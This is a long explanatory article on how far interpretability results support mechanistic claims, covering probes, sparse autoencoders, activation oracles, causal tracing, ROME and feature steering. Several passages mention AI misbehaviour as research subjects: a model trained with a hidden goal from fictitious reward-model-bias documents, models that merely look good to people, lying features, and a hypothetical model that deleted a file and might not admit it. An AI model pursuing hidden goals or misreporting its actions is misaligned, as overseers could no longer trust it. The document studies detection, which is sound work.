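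Google DeepMind similarly classifies the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as work with "model internals" but not as interpretability, because the researchers used the internals mainly to control the model rather than to explain it.

This reply supports claims about what a method achieved under the conditions tested. SHIFT did raise accuracy on the balanced biographies from 62% to 93%, and CircuitLasso did run faster, whatever the explanation. The reply can also justify choosing one tool over another for similar models and data. It does not support the claim that the ablated features are the ones the model generally uses to represent gender, or that SAEs divide a model's computation into its real parts.

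It also gives little support to predictions about very different conditions, although such predictions are the reason for using proxy tasks. One proposed use of SHIFT is to distinguish between models that behave identically in every available test but for different reasons. For example, one model might do what people want, while another does what merely looks good to them. Researchers could not check SHIFT's results on such models by measuring accuracy, as they did with the biographies. If SHIFT only removes features tied to particular words, its success on Bias in Bios is no reason to expect it to work on these models.

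Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make this point against the pragmatic approach in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They accept that some methods work impressively well, and cite a study in which concepts extracted from a chess program improved the play of grandmasters. But they note that interventions that look effective on benchmarks frequently fail on different kinds of input, so they want researchers to state the conditions under which a result should carry over to new cases.

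## How detection tasks can be passed without knowing the mechanism

A detector can score well for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism behind a behaviour. The data may contain a cue that correlates with the label, so the detector picks up the cue instead of the property. The activations may encode the property even though the model doesn't use it. Or the detector may be powerful enough to compute the answer itself. Researchers have controls for each of these problems.

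### Cues in the data

Suppose a researcher wants to detect deception and has 100 deceptive texts and 100 honest ones, and the word "frankly" appears in 90 of the deceptive texts and 10 of the honest ones. A detector that calls a text deceptive whenever it contains "frankly" would classify 90% of the texts correctly. A probe could get the same score by detecting from the model's activations whether the word is present. Testing on more texts from the same source would not reveal that the probe relies on the word, because the word would predict deception equally well in those texts.

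Now suppose the researcher collects new texts in which "frankly" appears in 50 of the 100 deceptive texts and 50 of the 100 honest ones. The detector is right about 50 texts in each group, so it scores 50%, no better than chance. It gets this score whenever the word is equally common in both groups.

Real datasets have had this flaw. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) notes that models could often get the right answer on popular datasets after seeing only one of the two sentences. The paper also describes an imaginary dataset in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. If a neuron makes a model choose a masculine word when translating into Spanish, a researcher could label it "doctor" or "male", and nothing in that dataset would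 show which label was right.

To rule out a cue, researchers can compare cases that share it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a particular activation from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising an activation's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on the result. These control probes could still use position, but nothing else. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another. This rules out position as the full explanation, but it doesn't rule out other cues that nobody has thought of.

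### SAE probes on new kinds of data

Researchers hoped that SAEs would make probes less dependent on such cues. If an SAE has a feature for harmful intent, a probe limited to a few features might use that one and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested probes on SAE features. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes on around 20 features did well on new prompts of the same kind, but not on other kinds. Ordinary linear probes also did worse on the unfamiliar kinds when the researchers trained them on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the model's original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

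Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes had an advantage over standard methods in four difficult conditions: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets. But when they added SAE probes to a toolkit of standard methods and chose among the methods by validation score, the larger toolkit did not do consistently better.

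There is at least one counterexample. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire worked with the technology company Rakuten on classifiers that detect personal data in users' messages. They had to train the classifiers on synthetic messages and apply them to real ones, and those built on SAE features still worked well on the real messages.

Researchers disagree about what the failures mean. Marks doubts that DeepMind's result shows much about SAEs. He thinks the team mainly tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he would prefer a test in which people read the feature labels and decide which features the probe may use. Some of DeepMind's researchers replied that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Both sides can accept that good scores on familiar data did not reliably predict which probe would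 work on unfamiliar data.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

A high probe score may reflect what the probe learned rather than how the model organises information. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Researchers identified this problem several years before the current debate.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech off the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. There is no pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity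 as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could also memorise most of the random tags. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular method for keeping probes simple, did not reliably improve selectivity.

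Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model, such as which layer better represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there, which a probe can use to memorise tags.

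This explanation implies that control tasks don't purely measure a probe's capacity, because success on the random tags depends partly on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, so it looked like the least selective probe in the study, although another test in the study had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that if the control score came only from the probe, the probe should be able to learn the random tags from any activations.

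Researchers still use controls of this kind. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small models that track a running property of a sequence, such as whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the correct labels scored at least 99.97%, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, so memorisation is not a plausible explanation for the high score.

### Random networks

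Another control applies the same method to a model that has learned nothing. If the results are equally good, the results from the trained model can't be evidence of anything it learned.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, Marks's example of an insight that may be illusory, by randomizing the model's weights. Some methods then produced different maps, but others still highlighted the outlines of objects, which looked like an explanation.

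Heap and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs. They trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights, had a language model label the features, and scored each label by how well it predicted when the feature would be active on new text. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers. A random network still turns different texts into different activations, so an SAE can find patterns that come from the text. A good labelling score therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to compute a feature or the pattern was already in its input, though this doesn't mean that the features of trained models are meaningless.

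Méloux and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs. Without a correction for the thousands of comparisons, the standard analysis found "active" regions in its brain. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to test explanations against a null hypothesis, for example by running the same analysis on a random network. Joshi and colleagues draw a related lesson from this work, that even a well-designed metric can give meaningless structure a high score if researchers have not first specified exactly what quantity they want to estimate.

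### Information the model doesn't use

Even if a probe passes all these controls, which shows that training put the property in the activations, the model may not use that property.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, since any large change to the activations might make BERT's predictions worse.

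With its activations intact, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (This was in a setting where the word itself was visible in the input.)

| Property | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Accuracy of the probe | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
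| Part of speech (fine) | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases begin and end far better than chance, yet BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed that information. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer, and that the final layer still contains them even though BERT no longer uses them.

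Joshi and colleagues gave part of speech as an example of unused information, but removing it did considerable damage in these experiments, so phrase boundaries are the better example. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT needed the information, though six is a small number.

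### Descriptions of activations

Some newer tools use a language model, called a verbalizer, to describe an activation from another model, the target, or to answer a question about it. The verbalizer has extensive knowledge of its own, so it is especially hard to tell where a correct answer came from.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether verbalizers provide anything that a person could not get from the target's input and output. They began with a standard benchmark of simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. The verbalizer received activations from a text that mentioned the country, while a baseline received the text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two verbalization methods and the baseline both answered 64% of questions correctly. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored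 68% and the better method 61%.

The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the target's activations and then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the better verbalizer on most categories of fact. A verbalizer could therefore pass the benchmark by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, an explanation now known as text inversion.

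Li and colleagues then designed a test that this strategy should fail. They trained target models on biographies of fictional people and gave the verbalizers activations from text that contained only a person's name:

- When the attributes fitted the names, in the sense that a person's name suggested their country, the better method named the right country 72% of the time.
- When the researchers shuffled the attributes, so that names no longer gave a clue, this fell to 3%.
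- When the names and attributes were all made up, both methods scored zero on every attribute.

They also reversed the set-up by training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up people. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, since the target had no information about them. But the better method from the earlier tests scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute, because the verbalizer supplied the answers itself.

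### Newer activation readers

Later tools have done better on this kind of test. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (*Activation Oracles*, 2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples covering a much wider range of questions. They rebuilt the test with shuffled attributes and used oracles trained only on the original models, which had never encountered the fictional people. For three open models, the oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle answered 35% correctly. The text contained only a name, so neither text inversion nor the oracle's own knowledge easily explains the improvement. Some of the information must have come from the activations, although the oracles missed most of it.

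Text inversion is harder to rule out on everyday inputs. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives the example of a model that is about to abandon one approach to a problem and try another. If the preceding text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered nearby words. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways and reported that usability improved substantially but capability only marginally. They still describe text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating the oracles.

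Natural language autoencoders don't rely on questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The verbalizer has less to guess from because it isn't given leading questions. But its descriptions sometimes quote the input or include false details, and the researchers warn that it could in principle infer things that the activation does not encode.

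In one of their successes, an AI agent investigated the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden goal. That model's training data included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. With an NLA, the agent could discover why the model was misbehaving without seeing its training data, and the NLA's descriptions sometimes mentioned the Oxford study by name. However, the researchers had created the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbalizer had already learned from those documents. The result therefore leaves open whether the activation contained the information or merely prompted the verbalizer to recall it, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the model learned. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise reports cases where explanations drew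 on the verbalizer's own processing rather than the target's.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers trained on ordinary models, unchanged, to copies of those models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three copies of the same model processed identical text, the same verbalizer gave a different answer for each, so the differences must have come from the activations.

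Even this test needs a check for false positives. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted how often each secret word appeared in descriptions of models with a different secret. Most words rarely did, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of these descriptions. A verbalizer that mentions "book" this often would often appear to identify the "book" model's secret even without detecting it.

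Whether information counts as privileged also depends on who is reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, phrasing each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better with the text alone than Qwen did with either. The descriptions brought out information that Qwen had failed to report, but an able reader could have found it in the text without looking inside the model.

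### From detecting a property to finding a cause

A description can be accurate and still not identify why the model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation-reading tools help identify the reason. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

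The researchers collected many such experiments on behaviour that models showed without being trained to. They then gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult activation oracles, NLAs or SAE features. None of these tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone for either of the two main models studied, and the result held with different agents and settings.

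The tools' output almost always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. NLA descriptions included an explicit claim that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The agents had read-only access because an agent that could alter the model or its prompt could simply have run the experiment.

A detector's success supports only the claim that it can detect this property from these activations on inputs like those tested. Controls strengthen this claim by ruling out other explanations for the success, such as particular cues, memorisation by the probe, or knowledge the verbalizer already had.

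## How edits can work when the account behind them is wrong

An edit that changes a model's answer must have changed something that affects the answer, whereas a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers have therefore used edits to confirm claims about where a model stores a fact. They change the weights where the fact seems to be stored, see the answer change, and conclude that they had the right place. This conclusion doesn't follow if the same kind of edit would also have worked elsewhere.

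### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record every activation.
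2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the encodings of the words "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy back one clean activation, at a chosen layer and position.

The restored activation matters more the further the third run raises the probability of "Seattle" above its level in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that position came from MLPs rather than attention heads.

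Meng and colleagues then tested this finding with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key vector k into a value vector v, so that Wk = v. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first compute a key k\* for the Space Needle by averaging the MLP's internal activation at the end of the name over many short texts. Next they search for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it, while changing little else that the model predicts about the Space Needle. Finally they update the matrix:

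W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the vector Λ is scaled so that W′k\* = v\*. The update adds output in only one direction, and C limits its effect on other keys.

ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96% of cases when the researchers rephrased the prompt. Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

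### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

That comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing for each fact separately, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where edits are usually made. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work better on a fact traced to layer 6 than on one traced to layer 18.

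They measured success with a rewrite score, which is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse where tracing found more information. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

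Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models, which helps answer the objection that ROME's scores left little variation to explain. Those scores averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks where location seemed more likely to matter, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing was most useful for explaining edit success when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which closely resembles causal tracing. Even there, it explained only about 3% more of the variance.

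### Why both results can hold

Causal tracing and ROME can both work as described because tracing shows which activations carry information about the fact when the model runs normally, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another contributes.

An edit can add a new fact to a model without changing the old one. Suppose layer 17 normally adds 5 points to the score for "Seattle", and layer 6 adds nothing to the score for "Seattle" or "Paris". If researchers edit layer 6 so that it adds 12 points to "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even though layer 17 still adds 5 points to "Seattle".

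Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of those layers is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

Causal tracing still has some value. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped reveal the role of MLPs at the end of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other positions.

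### A patch that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a similar problem in activation patching when researchers patch only one direction instead of a whole activation. To patch along a direction v of length 1, they take the component along v from run A and put it into run B, leaving the rest of B's activation alone:

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

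In a simple example, an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 if John's does, but it has no effect on later layers. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is always 0. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for a Mary-first sentence and (−1, 0) for a John-first sentence.

Patching the first number from the Mary sentence into the John sentence gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer. Patching the second replaces 0 with 0. But if researchers patch along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, they get:

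(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, which never happens in a normal run, and the answer changes. The first number correlates with the order of the names and the second affects the answer, but nothing connects them in normal runs. The diagonal seems to carry the order because it combines the two. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

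They looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the layer-8 MLP contributes little to this task. They used an optimiser to find a direction in that MLP that would shift the model towards "John" when patched from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. For comparison, they did the same in the running total after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores for the two names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

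| What the researchers patched | Layer-8 MLP | Running total after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction the optimiser found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence later layers by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model get the right answer. In the running total, all three patches worked. The researchers tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, so the MLP result was not just overfitting. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

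This also helps explain the results of Hase and colleagues. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit does almost the same thing as an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore work by opening a dormant path in a layer that doesn't normally hold the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in ROME, since an edit is meant to change the model. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

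### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test. Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used.

Their counterexample comes from a small network in the original paper. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third number as the one that really carries the signal. If researchers run the network on input 1 but patch in the third number from a run on input 5, the output rises from 1 to 5, as it should.

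But the direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Without that part, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the original effect. The test would therefore count the correct direction as an illusion.

A large drop is therefore not enough to establish an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had other evidence, including the patches of the whole MLP and the experiment with random weights. They also acknowledged that in the tiny network, which direction looks genuine depends on the choice of axes. They think the distinction is better founded in real models, where attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions.

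Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often perform a task together, so a consistent shift of almost half the gap matters even if one component can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also object that each factual recall direction was fitted and tested on the same pair of facts. That objection doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME, which didn't use those directions.

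The two groups agree more about this MLP than about how to describe a direction that affects the answer only when someone patches it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the running total, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the order of the names. They see the existence of such a direction as a fact about how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely to be true of every MLP where such a direction exists.

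### Edits aimed at where the model looks up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that a better account of the mechanism helps. Earlier research had divided factual recall into two stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, some MLPs look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Because causal tracing measures only effects on the output, Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the extraction stage. An edit there could leave the old sport in the activations, so a different question might still elicit it.

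They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by assigning a new sport to 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict the sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers, and compared this with fine-tuning parts chosen by causal tracing, parts chosen at random, or the whole model. The localised versions all had the same number of trainable parameters.

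The differences appeared when they changed the test. On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the lookup stage gave the new answer more often than any others, by over 40 percentage points. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits at the lookup stage. Probes could also still detect the old sport in the early layers of the models edited by causal tracing, with almost 100% accuracy. (This last result is less independent than the others, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers.)

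The advantage did not appear in every experiment. When Guo and colleagues edited the model to associate every athlete in one sport with golf, most choices of location worked about equally well. Relearning helped compare locations only in the experiment with individual athletes, because in the others it was too easy or too hard wherever they edited.

Other work offers some evidence that location can matter. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that edits to Llama-2 worked less well when researchers chose the neurons at random. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that targeting helps mainly with factual knowledge, because the MLP circuits behind it tend to stay in place during further training.

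### Which successes are more diagnostic

A changed answer to the edited prompt is the weakest evidence, and some tests overstate how often edits produce one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that researchers often feed the model the correct words of the answer as it generates, which prevents an early mistake from causing later ones. When models had to generate the whole answer themselves, every editing method did worse.

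Rephrasing the prompt is a slightly harder test, but the rephrased prompts in CounterFact keep the subject's name. ROME acts at the end of the name, so the same edit takes effect whatever words follow. This could also cause the failures that *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports when a prompt contains a simple "not". The paper argues that standard scores miss these failures because they include no negative cases.

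In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much harder tests on Llama 3.3 70B. After inserting the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had learned something false, and had another model argue with it. AlphaEdit, a leading method for editing selected weights, did badly throughout, although the researchers had to split each detailed story into single-sentence edits to use it. Training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true often worked, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge.

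The second method involves no account of where the model stores anything, so an edit can generalise widely and withstand challenges even if the researchers who made it know nothing about the mechanism. Passing these harder tests is evidence for an account only if the edit succeeds because of the location the account identifies. To show that, researchers have to keep the editing method and the number of trainable weights the same, change only the location, and find that the proposed location does better. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is therefore more informative about the mechanism than ROME's high scores or the success of the synthetic documents.

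A still more direct test uses a model in which the location is known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let those details update only a preselected set of weights. Leading methods for removing knowledge stopped the models from giving the details, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method removed the details much more robustly when the researchers gave it the correct weights. This shows that knowing the location can help, but the researchers had scattered those weights at random through most of the network, and ordinary training may arrange facts very differently.

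## Whether steering with a sparse-autoencoder feature confirms what the feature means

An edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, and steering can mislead researchers about a feature's meaning in much the same way. To check the label of an SAE feature, researchers often add the feature's direction to a model's activations and read what the model writes. If a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label seems right. But a label can stand for any of three claims:

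- The feature is active when the concept is present in the text.
- Adding the feature's direction produces behaviour related to the concept.
- The model itself uses the direction to represent the concept when nobody is intervening.

A feature's label can correctly describe when the feature is active without predicting what steering with it does, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two sets of weights. For each feature, an encoder computes how active the feature is, z = σ(w·h + b), where h is the model's activation, w and b are learned, and σ sets low values to zero. A decoder holds the feature's direction d. The label usually comes from passages where z is high, so it depends on w, whereas steering adds d to h. The SAE's training also doesn't measure what the model's later layers do with d.

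### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known use of steering as validation is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, one of which seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge.

To support a feature's label, "Scaling Monosemanticity" aimed to show that the concept was reliably present when the feature was active, and that intervening on the feature produced relevant behaviour. To test the first claim, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well the text matched the label in about 1,000 examples per feature. The Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments. The feature was also active on images of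 the bridge, although the sparse autoencoder was trained only on text.

For the second part, they clamped the feature, which means fixing z at a chosen value α. Because the reconstruction is a sum, this has the same effect as adding the direction with a strength that varies from token to token:

h′ = h + (α − z)d

This steered the model toward responses about the bridge, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) calls the result a famous example.

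The two tests together are good evidence for this label. A random change to the activations would hardly ever make a model mention one particular bridge, and few other concepts would explain both results. For an abstract label, many more concepts could explain the same results. Templeton and colleagues also found features related to lying, and warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

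### A feature labelled "honesty"

Suppose a sparse-autoencoder feature is labelled "honesty". Researchers add its direction to a model's activations while the model answers questions, and a judge's average rating of the answers' honesty rises from 5 to 7 out of 10. The feature might represent honesty, but two other explanations also fit this result. The feature might encode formal register, and the judge might find formal answers more trustworthy. Or it might promote hedging words such as "perhaps" and "I think", and the judge might mistake hedging for honesty. Either could also explain how the feature got its label, if the honest passages in the data were more formal or more hedged than the dishonest ones.

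All three readings predict a higher rating every time, so the researchers need tests on which they disagree.

| Test while steering | If the feature encodes honesty | If it encodes formal register | If it promotes hedging words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A judge rates ordinary answers | Higher ratings | Higher ratings | Higher ratings |
| The model has a reason to lie and must answer with one letter | More true answers | No change | No change |
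| The model has deleted a file, and a user asks whether it did | "Yes" more often | No more admissions, but stiffer wording | "I may have" more often |
| The model writes a text message to a friend | Little change in style | Fewer contractions | More "maybe" and "I guess" |

The one-letter test distinguishes honesty from formal register, because a single letter has no register. The question about the file distinguishes honesty from hedging, because the honest answer is a plain yes. The text message distinguishes register from hedging, because people can hedge in casual language.

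If a feature behaves as the honesty reading predicts on all of these tests, it can make the model more honest, but the model may not use it in normal runs. The added direction might work through a path that is normally dormant, like the one Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. To test whether the model uses the feature, the researchers could ablate it on ordinary prompts where it is active and the model tells the truth, and see whether the model starts to lie.

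### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well various methods detect a concept and steer a model toward it. The concepts came from the labels of published SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, 500 for each of four layers. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish passages that contained the concept from passages that didn't, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

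In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it. Another language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 would score 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to test it.

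The table gives averages over the four layers. A detection score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
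| Difference in mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to include the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with an SAE feature. The comparison between detection and steering matters more for the meaning of features, because it shows that a feature can track a concept closely and still be a poor way to produce it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled data to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 and steering got slightly worse. The linear probe was likewise among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering.

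With every method, stronger steering also made responses follow the instruction less well. A researcher who checks only whether the concept appears in the output would miss this, and could mistake a model that can no longer talk about anything else for a successful demonstration.

The low SAE scores may be due to faulty labels rather than a bad dictionary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels lean toward particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

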